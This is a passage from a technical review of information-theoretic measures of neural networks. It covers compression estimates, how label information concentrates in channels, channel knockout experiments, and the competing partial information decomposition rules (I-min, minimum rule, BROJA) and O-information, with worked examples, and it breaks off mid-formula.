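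In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, early stopping often ended training before this compression began. Early stopping halts training when accuracy on held-out images stops improving, so Wickstrøm and colleagues suggested that compression might be linked to overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training images. In the 2023 journal version, they qualify this suggestion by pointing to double descent, in which a large network's performance on new data gets worse and then improves as training continues.

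### What tuning to the labels does to the estimate

Choosing σ to bring out the classes affects both curves. The effect is easy to calculate for an idealised batch of 100 images, ten from each of ten classes, with one distance between any two images of the same class and another between any two images of different classes. The table compares a kernel of the aligned width with a wide kernel that gives images of different classes a similarity of 0.8. Information and entropy are in bits.

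| Squared distance between classes, relative to within | Label information, wide kernel | Label information, aligned width | Layer entropy, aligned width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no class structure) | 0.78 | 3.16 | 6.44 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.18 | 6.41 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 3.31 | 5.89 |
| Images of a class identical | 1.25 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

In the first row, the distances are unrelated to the labels. Alignment still selects a width at which any two images have a similarity of 1/11, and the layer seems to have 95% of the maximum label information. This is because such a narrow kernel makes nearly every image distinct, and distinct images identify their labels. The aligned estimate rises by only 0.16 bits between no class structure and perfect class structure.

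Real distances vary much more than this, and the published curves show label information rising early in training. Still, a high value in a hidden layer of VGG-16 is weak evidence that the layer has learned the classes. Shuffled labels would provide a baseline if σ were tuned to them as well.

The last column is relevant to compression. If the input's kernel separates all the images, the estimated information about the image equals the layer's entropy. That entropy falls from 6.44 bits to 3.32 as images of the same class move together, even if every image keeps slightly different activations and so no exact information is lost. The network classifies nearly all training images correctly, so they probably cluster more tightly than test images, which would explain why compression appears mainly on training data. Goldfeld and colleagues gave this explanation for small networks, and it seems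 the most likely one here too.

Wickstrøm and colleagues found that the width σ settled fairly quickly and then stayed almost constant, so later movements in the curves must come mostly from the activations rather than from changes in σ. They also checked the estimator on 100-dimensional Gaussian data whose entropy and mutual information they could calculate exactly, and the estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true values. But that check doesn't test the alignment rule, because they set σ to the median distance between samples.

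### Compression with other estimators

Jónsson and colleagues turned to MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation. MINE trains an auxiliary network f to distinguish real pairs, an image with its own activations, from shuffled pairs. The estimate is

average of f over real pairs − log(average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

which is a lower bound on the mutual information. VGG-16 needed 32 such networks, two for each layer, one for the image and one for the label. For each of the first 50 epochs of VGG-16's training, they trained all 32 for 1,000 epochs.

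In the later layers, information about the image began to fall after the first epoch. Information about the label approached its maximum of log₂ 10 in every layer except the first. The exact information about the image is infinite for continuous inputs, so the falling curves measure how well the auxiliary networks could match images to activations. This matching may get harder as activations cluster. Jónsson and colleagues describe these results as qualitative.

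*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) reported a similar pattern over a much longer run, 1,000 epochs of training VGG-16 and ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10. It used a layer's entropy as a proxy for the information the layer carries about the previous one. This entropy rose and then clearly fell, while information about the label kept increasing. Like the tensor-kernel curves, these measurements describe whole layers, so entropy could have fallen because a layer's channels became more alike or because each channel became less varied.

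Issitt and colleagues found no general compression. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with either rectifiers or tanh units, and measured information about the image, averaged over the last third of the layers, at the start of training and at the point of highest accuracy. Some networks lost information and others gained it, with no relation to accuracy, though networks with rectifiers tended to gain. Once label information had levelled off, the trend in image information was close to zero. They used held-out validation images, so the results fit the weak compression that Wickstrøm's group saw on test images, but the networks, data and estimators differ too much for a firmer comparison.

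### Label information in single channels

The main subject of Issitt and colleagues is how a layer's label information is spread over its channels. They used Imagenette2, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and trained from scratch with five random starting points for each randomised experiment. Their binned averages give each channel's information about the label, m, and dividing each m by the layer's total gives shares p that add up to 1. Three numbers then summarise how uneven the shares are in a layer with C channels:

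- The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income, is 0 when all channels have equal shares and close to 1 when a single channel has everything.
- The top-k% share is the part of the total held by the most informative k% of channels.
- Normalised entropy is −Σ p log p divided by log C. It is 1 for equal shares and 0 if one channel has everything.

Trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks had higher Gini coefficients and top-10% shares than randomly initialised ones, especially in the middle and later layers. Their normalised entropy was only modestly lower. In the trained networks, whole-layer information about the label rose with depth, while information about the image fell.

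Issitt and colleagues conclude that a small subset of channels carries "nearly all feature–label dependence", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. Suppose a tenth of the channels in a 512-channel layer held 90% of the label information, split equally, and the other channels split the rest equally. The Gini coefficient would be 0.80 and normalised entropy would drop to 0.72. If the same tenth held 30%, the Gini coefficient would be 0.20 and normalised entropy would still be 0.98. The random networks had fairly even shares, so a modest fall in normalised entropy looks much more like the second case.

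Sampling bias may also exaggerate the contrast with random networks. With 20 bins, ten classes and about 4,000 validation images, chance can add roughly 0.02 nats to each channel's estimate. If two channels in a random network truly carry 0.001 and 0.01 nats, they would appear to carry 0.021 and 0.030, which are nearly equal. Two channels in a trained network with 0.05 and 0.5 nats would appear to carry 0.07 and 0.52. The true ratio is ten to one in both networks, but only the trained network's information would look concentrated. Subtracting the estimate obtained with shuffled labels would remove most of this effect.

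### Removing the informative channels

Knockout experiments give better evidence that the ranking is meaningful. Issitt and colleagues ranked each layer's channels by label information and set the top ones to zero until they had removed 30, 50 or 70% of the layer's total. As controls, they removed the same number of channels at random or from the bottom of the ranking. They did not retrain the network after removing channels.

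At all three levels and in every architecture, removing the top-ranked channels reduced accuracy far more than removing random or bottom-ranked channels as controls. Zeroing channels weakens the signal that reaches the next layer, which could reduce accuracy by itself. A second version of the experiment therefore scaled up the remaining activations to restore the layer's original overall magnitude, and the results were much the same.

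They then repeated the test one class at a time, ranking channels by their information about that class and measuring accuracy only on its images. In VGG-16, removing 5% of the information typically meant removing 6 to 8 channels and lowered the class's accuracy by 1.5 to 2%, compared with 0.1 to 0.3% for the controls. Removing 10% meant removing 14 to 16 channels and roughly doubled the drop in accuracy. At 30%, accuracy fell by 7 to 19% for the most dependent classes, compared with about 0.5 to 1% for random removal.

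If all 512 channels in a layer carried equal shares, 10% of the information would take about 51 channels. It takes only 14 to 16, so the top channels carry, on average, more than three times the mean share. This concentration is substantial, but these channels still hold only 10% of the information.

*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes an older, contrasting result from Morcos and colleagues. They scored units by class selectivity, meaning how strongly a unit prefers one class, and found that the score correlated little with the accuracy lost when they removed the unit. Both findings can be true, because removing one unit may have no effect if others can compensate, whereas removing a large group of top-ranked channels also removes the ones that could compensate.

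### Why concentration is neither redundancy nor synergy

The Gini coefficient and its relatives use only each channel's own information about the label. They contain no term for two channels together. Take a label made of three independent bits a, b and c, and a bit r that describes the background of the image and has nothing to do with the label. Three layers of four channels could then look as follows, with information in bits:

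| Channels | Label information, one channel at a time | Joint label information | Lost without the first channel | Lost without the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, constant, constant | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, constant, constant | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| a, b, r, r xor c | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In all three layers, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 and the top half of the channels holds 100% of the summed information. But the first layer's informative channels are redundant, the second layer's are independent, and the third layer has a synergistic pair among the channels that appear useless.

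For the same reason, "removing 50% of the information" means removing half of a sum of single-channel values. In the first layer, removing one copy of *a* counts as removing half, although the layer loses no information.

*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* describes a trade-off between detail and computation. A full partial information decomposition needs information values for exponentially many subsets of units, whereas ranking units by their individual information and removing them cumulatively needs only one value per unit. The ranking method is therefore practical for real layers, but it can only suggest where redundancy or synergy might be.

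The knockouts give some evidence that few low-ranked channels in VGG-16 work in essential pairs like the last two in the table. If many did, removing a large group from the bottom of the ranking should cause a serious loss. The controls caused a small loss, but they removed only as many channels as the top group contained, so they may have left enough low-ranked channels in place to hide the damage.

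Issitt and colleagues come closest to testing redundancy when they compare the smallest set of non-overlapping channels that holds a given amount of label information with a set of overlapping channels that holds the same amount. The overlapping sets withstood disturbance well when they held a small share of the information, but removing them became harmful once they included much of the layer's most informative part. This would be expected if the channels can replace one another until too few are left. They infer that channels in early layers overlap heavily, while later layers contain specialised channels that no others can replace.

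They also copied top-ranked channels from one trained network into another with the same design but different random initial weights. Accuracy fell every time, by about as much as when they copied random or low-ranked channels. A channel that is highly informative in one network is evidently of little use to filters trained on different input channels.

### Rewarding label information during training

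Finally, Issitt and colleagues tried to produce informative layers directly. They used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether two kernel matrices show the same pattern of similarities:

HSIC = tr(K′L′) / (n − 1)²

K′ and L′ are the kernel matrices of a layer's averaged channels and of the labels, each shifted so its rows and columns sum to zero, and n is the batch size. Unlike a binned estimate, HSIC changes smoothly with the weights, so training can adjust it. The training loss is the usual one plus an HSIC term for every convolutional layer.

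After 100 epochs, VGG-16 reached a validation accuracy of 86.4% with the HSIC term and 79.4% without it. ResNet-18 improved only slightly, to 80.3%. With the term, each epoch of VGG-16 took 5 to 7% longer.

The seven-point gain in VGG-16 is large, but the published settings make it hard to attribute to HSIC. Each layer's HSIC term has a weight of 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. For a balanced batch of 64 images from ten classes, HSIC can't exceed about 0.1 per layer, so all 13 layers together can change the loss by only about 0.00001. Random guessing gives a loss of 2.3. The published formula also adds the HSIC term to a loss that training minimises, which would discourage dependence on the labels, but the description says the term rewards it. Perhaps the code uses a different sign or scale. If not, ordinary variation between training runs is a more likely source of the gain.

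Even if the gain is real, it isn't evidence about redundancy. Issitt and colleagues say that the regulariser reduces redundancy, but its formula compares a layer only with the labels, not the channels with one another. Two identical channels that separate the classes well can score as highly as two different ones.

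## Rules for separating redundancy from synergy

Separating redundancy from synergy in a pair of channels requires a rule that completes the three equations of partial information decomposition (PID), because neither the redundancy-synergy trade-off nor the concentration of label information gives the amount of either. Three of the best-known rules, I-min, the minimum rule and BROJA, can give three different answers for the same two channels.

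### The free number

Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, describe the missing number as the overlap, δ, which is the smaller of redundancy and synergy. If D is the trade-off, every solution of the three equations has the form

R = max(D, 0) + δ

S = max(−D, 0) + δ

Raising δ by one bit lowers each channel's unique information by one bit and raises redundancy and synergy by one bit each. The measurable information quantities stay the same.

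Suppose two channels are independent fair bits, and the target is on only when both channels are on. Each channel carries 0.31 bits about the target and the two together carry 0.81, so the trade-off is −0.19. If δ is 0, there is no redundancy, each channel has 0.31 bits of unique information, and synergy is 0.19. If δ is at its maximum of 0.31, neither channel has unique information, redundancy is 0.31, and synergy is 0.50. Van Santen and colleagues regard both answers as defensible, because the three information values don't determine whether the channels carry the same 0.31 bits.

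Rules that produce no negative parts all give the same split between redundancy and synergy only if one channel alone carries no information about the target, as in exclusive-or, or adds none to what the other channel supplies, as with exact copies.

### I-min compares amounts for each target value

Williams and Beer's own rule, I-min, compares the channels separately for each value of the target. The specific information that a channel C supplies about the value t is

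I(t; C) = Σ p(c | t) log₂ [p(t | c) / p(t)]

where the sum runs over the channel's values c. It is high if the channel makes t much more probable when t is the true value. I-min takes the smaller of the two channels' specific informations for each t and averages over the target's values:

R = Σ p(t) min[I(t; C₁), I(t; C₂)]

Two channels are therefore redundant to the extent that both give information about the same values. In Williams and Beer's example with three animals, one channel is on only for horses and the other only for dogs. When the animal is a horse, the horse channel supplies log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, while the dog channel, by being off, supplies log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. For a dog, these amounts are swapped. For a cat, both channels supply 0.58 bits. The smaller amount is 0.58 bits for every animal, so redundancy is 0.58 bits.

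The standard objection to I-min uses the two-bit copy, an example in which the target consists of two independent fair bits and each channel carries one of them. Whatever the target's value, each channel supplies exactly 1 bit about it, so I-min gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though the channels are independent and carry different bits. The equations then require 1 bit of synergy as well. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) traces the objection to Harder and colleagues, who argued that I-min treats channels that carry the same amount of information as if they carried the same information. This problem would arise if the target were a photograph and one channel registered the animal in it and the other the background.

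As a remedy, Harder and colleagues proposed the identity property, which requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the two channels when the target consists of just those channels. Redundancy is then zero for the two-bit copy. Liardi and colleagues describe an objection to this. The target's four values could equally be called A, B, C and D, which would remove any sign that it has two separate halves. Each channel rules out two of the four values, one of which the other channel also rules out. One later rule based on this idea gives the two-bit copy 0.42 bits of redundancy. Bertschinger and colleagues noticed another odd feature of I-min, that making the target more detailed can reduce the redundancy about it.

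### The minimum rule uses only single-channel informations

Barrett proposed a simpler rule in 2015 for Gaussian variables:

R = min[I(T; C₁), I(T; C₂)]

The minimum rule treats all the information the weaker channel carries about the target as also present in the stronger channel, without comparing individual target values.

Safaai and colleagues state the main consequence as a lemma, which takes only a few lines to prove. Let the first channel be the weaker one, so that R = I(T; C₁). The three PID equations then give

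U₁ = I(T; C₁) − R = 0

U₂ = I(T; C₂) − R = I(T; C₂) − I(T; C₁)

S = I(T; C₁, C₂) − R − U₁ − U₂ = I(T; C₁, C₂) − I(T; C₂)

Only synergy depends on how the channels relate to each other, because its formula is the only one that includes the joint information. Redundancy and unique information depend on what each channel carries alone.

Suppose two channels carry 0.3 and 0.5 nats about the target. They might be near duplicates, with the first a noisier version of the second. (Erasing the second channel's value at random for 40% of images would produce such a first channel.) Or they might be independent, each carrying information about a separate component of the target. The minimum rule gives the following values in nats:

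| Relation between the channels | Joint information | Redundancy | Unique to the first | Unique to the second | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first is a noisier copy of the second | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Independent, about separate components | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Removing the first channel loses no information in the upper row and 0.3 nats in the lower one, but its redundancy score is the same in both. A pruning method that relied on this score couldn't distinguish the two cases.

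Van Santen and colleagues prove that the minimum is the only function of the two single informations that keeps all parts nonnegative. In the upper row, redundancy minus synergy is 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.3, so redundancy below 0.3 would make synergy negative. Redundancy above 0.3 would make the first channel's unique information negative. The single informations are the same in both rows, so a rule based only on them must also give a redundancy of 0.3 in the lower row.

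In Safaai and colleagues' measurements, a channel's redundancy score correlated at 0.99 with its own information about the output margin. They treat this as a check on the lemma, not a discovery about networks. Their scoring procedure makes the agreement closer than the lemma requires. They pair each channel with the ten most informative other channels in its layer, take the smaller of the two channels' information in each pair, and average the results. For any channel outside the top ten, every partner is at least as informative, so the average is exactly the channel's own information. In a 512-channel layer, this applies to at least 502 channels, whether or not the network is trained.

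The minimum rule gives the highest synergy that any rule without negative parts allows. Van Santen and colleagues simulated binary targets whose log-odds were a sum of contributions from two sources, with no interaction term. The minimum rule assigned noticeable synergy in 86% of these cases, and in 46% it assigned synergy even though there was no net synergy. A positive synergy value under this rule is therefore weak evidence that two channels interact.

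### BROJA compares what each channel is good for

BROJA is named after the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, who published it in 2014. Griffith and Koch proposed the same measure independently. The measure starts from decision theory. If two people bet on the target and each sees one channel, the first channel has unique information only if the person who sees it can expect to do better than the other on some bet. Whether such a bet exists depends only on how each channel separately relates to the target.

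The rule therefore considers every joint distribution Q that preserves the relation between the first channel and the target and the relation between the second channel and the target. The relation between the two channels may vary. Redundancy is the largest trade-off that any of these distributions has:

R = max over Q of [I(T; C₁) + I(T; C₂) − I_Q(T; C₁, C₂)]

BROJA defines synergy as the actual joint information that two channels carry about the target, minus the smallest joint information among all distributions that preserve how each channel relates to the target. It therefore treats any information the two channels could share, given those relationships, as redundant.

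In the two-bit copy, the target fixes the values of both channels, so there is no alternative distribution to consider, and BROJA gives zero synergy. Redundancy minus synergy is also zero, so BROJA gives zero redundancy too.

The same reasoning applies when the target is the input image. The image determines every channel of an ordinary trained network, so again there is only one possible Q. For channels with finitely many values, BROJA's redundancy about the image therefore equals the mutual information between the two channels, and its synergy is zero. Under the minimum rule, the same pair has synergy unless the less informative channel is a function of the other. Yu and colleagues' suggestion that synergy about the image grows in wider layers may therefore be true under the minimum rule, but it can't be true under BROJA.

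Liardi and colleagues report two objections that critics have raised to BROJA. The first is that the alternative distributions can make the channels far more correlated than they really are, which inflates redundancy. In the example where the target is on only when both channels are on, the channels are independent, but BROJA gives them 0.31 bits of redundancy because neither has an advantage in any bet. The second is that the betting setup is too restrictive, because in a broader game-theoretic setting the advantage of owning one channel can depend on more than each channel's separate relation to the target.

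A more practical problem when the label is the target is that the redundancy values from BROJA, I-min and the minimum rule do not show whether two channels make the same mistakes, which determines whether removing one loses information. Suppose two channels each match a binary label for 90% of images. If they are wrong on the same images, they are duplicates and jointly carry 0.53 bits about the label. If their errors are independent, they jointly carry 0.74 bits. All three rules give 0.53 bits of redundancy in both cases and assign the extra 0.21 bits in the second case to synergy, because they calculate redundancy from each channel's separate relation to the label.

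### Five examples under four rules

The table gives redundancy first and synergy second, both in bits. The zero-overlap column sets δ to 0. Van Santen and colleagues show that, for two sources, this is equivalent to an information-theoretic version of Hi-Fi, a feature-importance method.

| Target and channels | Zero overlap | BROJA | I-min | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three animals; one channel for horses, one for dogs | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0 | 0.58, 0.33 | 0.92, 0.67 |
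| Two independent bits, one in each channel | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A bit that both channels carry, and the exclusive-or of two others | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| On only when both channels are on | 0, 0.19 | 0.31, 0.50 | 0.31, 0.50 | 0.31, 0.50 |
| A binary label; both channels 90% accurate, with independent errors | 0.32, 0 | 0.53, 0.21 | 0.53, 0.21 | 0.53, 0.21 |

In the three-animal example, the two channels have no synergy under BROJA, a third of a bit under I-min and two thirds of a bit under the minimum rule. The examples in the second and third rows have the same single-channel and joint information, and only BROJA distinguishes them.

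Van Santen and colleagues prove that redundancy never decreases from left to right in the table, for any distribution of two sources and a target. They also checked this on 800 random distributions. With two-valued variables, BROJA's median position was at the top of the permitted range, where its redundancy equals that of the minimum rule. With three-valued variables, it was 63% of the way up. BROJA found both redundancy and synergy in at least 91% of the distributions in each group, so finding both in a network is not surprising.

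For Gaussian variables with a single number as the target, the three named rules always agree. Safaai and colleagues' output margin is a single number, so replacing the minimum rule with BROJA wouldn't change their Gaussian estimates. Other rules would still give different values. For example, if two uncorrelated channels have correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 with the target, the three rules give 0.13 bits of redundancy. The I-dep rule, which James and colleagues derived from a hierarchy of constraints on the joint distribution, gives 0.04 bits, and assuming zero overlap gives none.

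### Properties that no rule can combine

Further research may not find a rule that satisfies everyone, because some of the properties people want are incompatible. Matthias and colleagues prove that no rule can have all three of the following, even for two channels:

- No part of the decomposition is negative.
- Renaming the target's values, or listing its components in another order, changes nothing.
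- Redundancy about a target with two components equals the redundancy about one component plus the redundancy about the other, given the first. This is the chain rule, which mutual information obeys.

The proof uses two independent fair bits, A and B, as channels. The target consists of A and X, where X is the exclusive-or of A and B. If A is taken first, the redundancy about it is zero because channel B carries no information about A. Given A, channel A provides no further information about X, so the redundancy about X is also zero and the total is 0 bits. If X is taken first, the redundancy about it is zero because neither channel alone carries information about X. But given X, each channel determines A, so the redundancy about A is 1 bit and the total is 1 bit. The redundancy about the same target therefore depends on the order in which its components are taken.

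I-min, the minimum rule and BROJA don't satisfy the chain rule, so redundancy about a detailed label need not equal the redundancy about its broad category, such as animal or vehicle, plus the redundancy about the exact label within that category. Liardi and colleagues prove that the chain rule conflicts with Williams and Beer's basic conditions. These require that the order of the channels doesn't matter, that a single channel's redundancy equals its mutual information with the target, and that adding a channel never increases redundancy. Rules that satisfy the chain rule can produce negative parts, which their supporters interpret as misinformation.

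With three or more channels, another three desired properties conflict: no part is negative, renaming changes nothing, and two independent channels have no redundancy about a target consisting of just those two channels. Rauh and colleagues discovered this conflict in 2014, and Matthias and colleagues have since shown that it follows from weaker assumptions. In an example with channels A, B and X, the target is all three together. Any two channels are independent and determine the third, so the target is a renamed version of any pair, and every pair must have zero redundancy. But each channel carries 1 bit about the target. Without redundancy they would carry 3 bits in total, and the target has only 2, so at least one pair must have some redundancy. I-min and the minimum rule avoid the contradiction by allowing independent channels to be redundant. BROJA has all three properties for two channels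 but provides no full decomposition for more.

In this example, if every pair has zero redundancy, the parts add up to 3 bits, but the joint information is 2 bits. In *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) instead attribute this mismatch to PID's assumption that the whole equals the sum of its parts. For three channels that are themselves the target, they propose a new sum that leaves out one of three equal synergistic terms. Liardi and colleagues point out that a version of Lyu, Clark and Raviv's inconsistency proof assumes, without stating it, that no part is negative. Without that assumption, a part of −1 bit would bring the total back to 2 bits.

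*Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) argues that no choice of axioms can solve the problem. PID labels each part by the groups of channels that can supply it. Lyu and colleagues construct two systems, each with three channels and a three-bit target. In both systems, each target bit is available from one channel alone or from the other two together, and a different channel suffices for each bit. In one system the target bits are independent, so the channels carry 3 bits about the target. In the other, the third target bit is the exclusive-or of the first two, so the channels carry only 2 bits. The parts have the same labels and sizes in both systems, so they can't determine the total information about the target.

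This argument depends on giving each target bit its own part, even when the other two bits determine it. I-min and the minimum rule don't assign parts this way, and under both rules the parts add up to the joint information for any number of channels. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) concludes that no measure built on PID's structure can always make the whole equal the sum of its parts. That conclusion is too broad unless it excludes rules like these two. The construction does show that describing which channels can supply each bit leaves out how the bits depend on one another.

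### The case for keeping PID

PID users can reply that impossibility theorems only restrict which properties a rule can combine. Matthias and colleagues compare their result to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no ranked voting system can meet a certain set of reasonable conditions. For two channels, the known restrictions are mild. If a rule satisfies Williams and Beer's basic conditions, known theorems exclude only the chain rule among the 20 properties that Liardi and colleagues examined. BROJA has 16 of the 20, more than any other rule they reviewed.

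A stronger defence of some rules is that their results have a definite meaning. BROJA determines whether one channel could replace another in every bet on the target, and Matthias and colleagues suggest that such a meaning may justify losing the chain rule. Other researchers have interpreted the parts of a decomposition as rates at which people communicating in public can agree on a secret key. Liardi and colleagues advise choosing a rule by its intended use. The parts must be nonnegative if they represent information that someone could transmit or exploit, but negative parts make sense if a source can mislead an observer. With noisy data, a rule should also be continuous, so that small errors in the probabilities don't cause large jumps in the result. I-min, the minimum rule and BROJA are all continuous.

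An operational meaning is useful only if it matches the researcher's question. BROJA compares bettors who each see one channel and make the best possible use of it. The later layers of a trained network have fixed weights and use many channels together, so a channel might still be necessary to the network even if another could replace it in every bet.

Defenders also cite agreement between rules, some of which is automatic. Every rule gives the same value of R − S, so the rules always match on which is larger, redundancy or synergy. Van Santen and colleagues discuss a study of psychological symptoms that reported consistent patterns across five measures. To the extent that the patterns concern which of the two is larger, this consistency was guaranteed. If the measures also rank pairs similarly by the share of synergy, that is an empirical result. Safaai and colleagues' check with BROJA,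 which preserved the broad pattern of their findings, is evidence of this more useful kind.

Some claims hold under every rule that allows no negative parts. Redundancy is at least as large as a positive trade-off, and synergy is at least as large as the absolute value of a negative one. If one channel has more information about the target than its partner, its unique information is at least the difference, which is 0.2 nats for the channels with 0.3 and 0.5 nats. A researcher can report the full range of possible redundancy and synergy instead of choosing a rule.

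Van Santen and colleagues also describe a way to test for one kind of synergy without a redundancy rule. The test fits the maximum-entropy distribution that preserves the pairwise relations among the two channels and the target, and checks whether the data depart from it. An exclusive-or target produces a departure of one bit. A target that is on only when both channels are on produces none, although it has net synergy, because the pairwise relations already account for that synergy. The standard version of the test needs at least a few images for each combination of values. With ten bins per channel, 100 classes and 5,000 images, there is an average of only half an image per combination, so the test then needs exact or simulated p-values.

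## Groups larger than pairs

I-min, the minimum rule and BROJA split the information that two channels carry about a target. A layer can also hold information that no pair of its channels carries, and averages over pairs miss it.

### Parity

Suppose three channels are independent fair bits and the label is their parity, which is 1 when an odd number of them are on. Any one or two of the channels carry 0 bits of information about the label, because the unseen channels leave both labels equally likely. All three together determine the label, so they carry 1 bit.

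Each pair has a redundancy-synergy trade-off of 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, and any rule that doesn't allow negative parts gives the pair zero redundancy, unique information and synergy. A pairwise average like the one Yu and colleagues used can't distinguish these channels from noise.

Pairwise averages can also miss redundancy. Suppose the target is the image and three channels carry the bits a, b and a xor b. Any two of these channels are independent, so every exact pairwise trade-off is zero. But any two also determine the third, so the layer could lose one of them without losing information. In a layer made up of separate triples like this, one in three channels would be superfluous, and the pairwise average would still be zero.

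Triples are hard to measure directly. A 512-channel layer has 22 million of them, compared with 130,816 pairs, and each triple needs far more images. With ten bins per channel, 100 classes and 5,000 images, the first-order formula for sampling bias gives 0.98 nats for a pair of uninformative channels. For a triple it gives 9.9 nats, more than twice the 4.6 nats of uncertainty in the label. Using two bins per channel reduces the triple's bias to 0.07 nats, but then the measurement can only detect patterns of high and low values.

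### The number of parts

With three channels, partial information decomposition has kinds of information that a pair can't have. For example, some information may be available from the third channel alone, or from the first and second together, but in no other way. Each part of the decomposition corresponds to one such list of the smallest groups of channels that can supply the information. The number of possible lists grows extremely fast:

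| Channels | Mutual informations available as equations | Parts to determine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

A redundancy rule supplies the missing equations, but every part must still be computed. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, put the practical limit at five sources, while even the narrowest convolutional layers in VGG-16 have 64 channels. They list several workarounds, such as computing only selected parts, decomposing small subsets, or using summaries that need far fewer calculations. Researchers have tried all of these on neural networks, though mostly on fully connected layers.

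### O-information

One such summary is the O-information of Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*. It is the difference between two measures of how strongly a group of variables depend on one another. Total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

TC = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

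Dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus whatever uncertainty remains about each variable once all the others are known:

DTC = H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others)

The O-information is Ω = TC − DTC. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does.

In the parity example, the three channels and their label are four variables whose separate entropies add up to 4 bits. Their joint entropy is 3 bits because the channels determine the label, so TC is 1. Any three of the variables determine the fourth, so DTC equals the joint entropy, 3. The O-information is 1 − 3 = −2 bits. If all three channels are instead copies of a binary label, the joint entropy is 1 bit, so TC is 3, DTC is 1 and the O-information is +2. Rosas and colleagues prove that these are the lowest and highest O-information values possible for four binary variables.

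For two channels and a target, the O-information equals the redundancy-synergy trade-off. For larger groups it has the same main weakness, because it measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, and the two can cancel. Gutknecht and colleagues describe four channels that carry the bits a, b, z and z, with the pair (a xor b, z) as target. The bit a xor b is purely synergistic, while z is available from either of two channels. TC and DTC are both 3 bits, so the O-information, which is their difference, is zero.

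*Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* (2026) explains that the O-information treats all variables alike and, unlike PID, has no target. This is a further difficulty when the question concerns the label, which counts as just one more variable. Suppose three channels all carry the same bit about the background of the image, and the label has nothing to do with the background. The O-information of the channels and the label is +1 bit, all of it peer overlap, although the channels carry no information about the label. Subtracting the O-information of the channels alone would correct this, giving 0 here and leaving −2 for parity.

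### Synergy in the last hidden layer

In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) applied the O-information to trained networks. The networks were fully connected rather than convolutional, with three hidden layers of 20 units each and ten output units. Clauw and colleagues trained 20 networks on MNIST for 50 epochs from different random seeds, and each reached at least 96% accuracy.

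For each layer, they searched for the groups of units that, together with the label, had the lowest and highest O-information on the 10,000 test images. They checked every group of six units (a 20-unit layer has 38,760) and built larger groups by adding one unit at a time to the best group so far. They estimated the entropies with a Gaussian copula, which converts each variable's values to ranks, maps the ranks onto a bell curve and then applies the Gaussian formulas.

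Redundancy dominated the first layer and synergy the last hidden layer. Clauw and colleagues suggest that early units detect general features such as edges, which many classes share, while late units specialise. They acknowledge that their result seems to contradict earlier ablation work by Liu, Amjad and Geiger, who found redundancy in the last layers.

One experiment tested whether the synergistic groups matter by resetting their units to their initial weights and retraining them while the rest of the network stayed frozen. This method is based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a network contains a smaller one that can match its performance when trained alone. Retraining the synergistic groups reduced accuracy less than retraining random groups or groups of units with high individual information about the label. The two rankings used to select units by individual information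 did about as well as random selection.

This is good evidence that the search finds useful groups, but their usefulness may not come from synergy. A ranking by individual information can select several near copies of one unit, while a group with low O-information is unlikely to contain many of them. A group selected only for low correlation among its units might do equally well, but the experiment did not include such a group as a control.

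The Gaussian copula also limits which kinds of synergy the search can find. It uses only correlations between pairs of variables. These are all zero in the parity example, so it would estimate an O-information of zero instead of −2. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, tested this limitation by generating data with higher-order structure and fitting models with only pairwise interactions to it. The models closely reproduced the means and covariances but underestimated synergy, and the error grew with the number of variables. Clauw and colleagues may therefore have missed synergy in every layer.

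*Statistical Dark Matter* also reports that fewer than one in a thousand randomly generated Gaussian systems of eight variables had a positive O-information. Real networks aren't random Gaussian systems, but a negative value in a large group still need not come from training. Measuring untrained networks would show how much of the synergy comes from training.

### How many units a piece of information needs

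Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, published in a journal in 2023, came to a nearly opposite conclusion about depth. They asked how many units an observer must read together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. Each part of a full PID has a smallest group of units that can supply it. If that group has m units, the representational complexity is

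C = Σ (m × information in the part) / joint information

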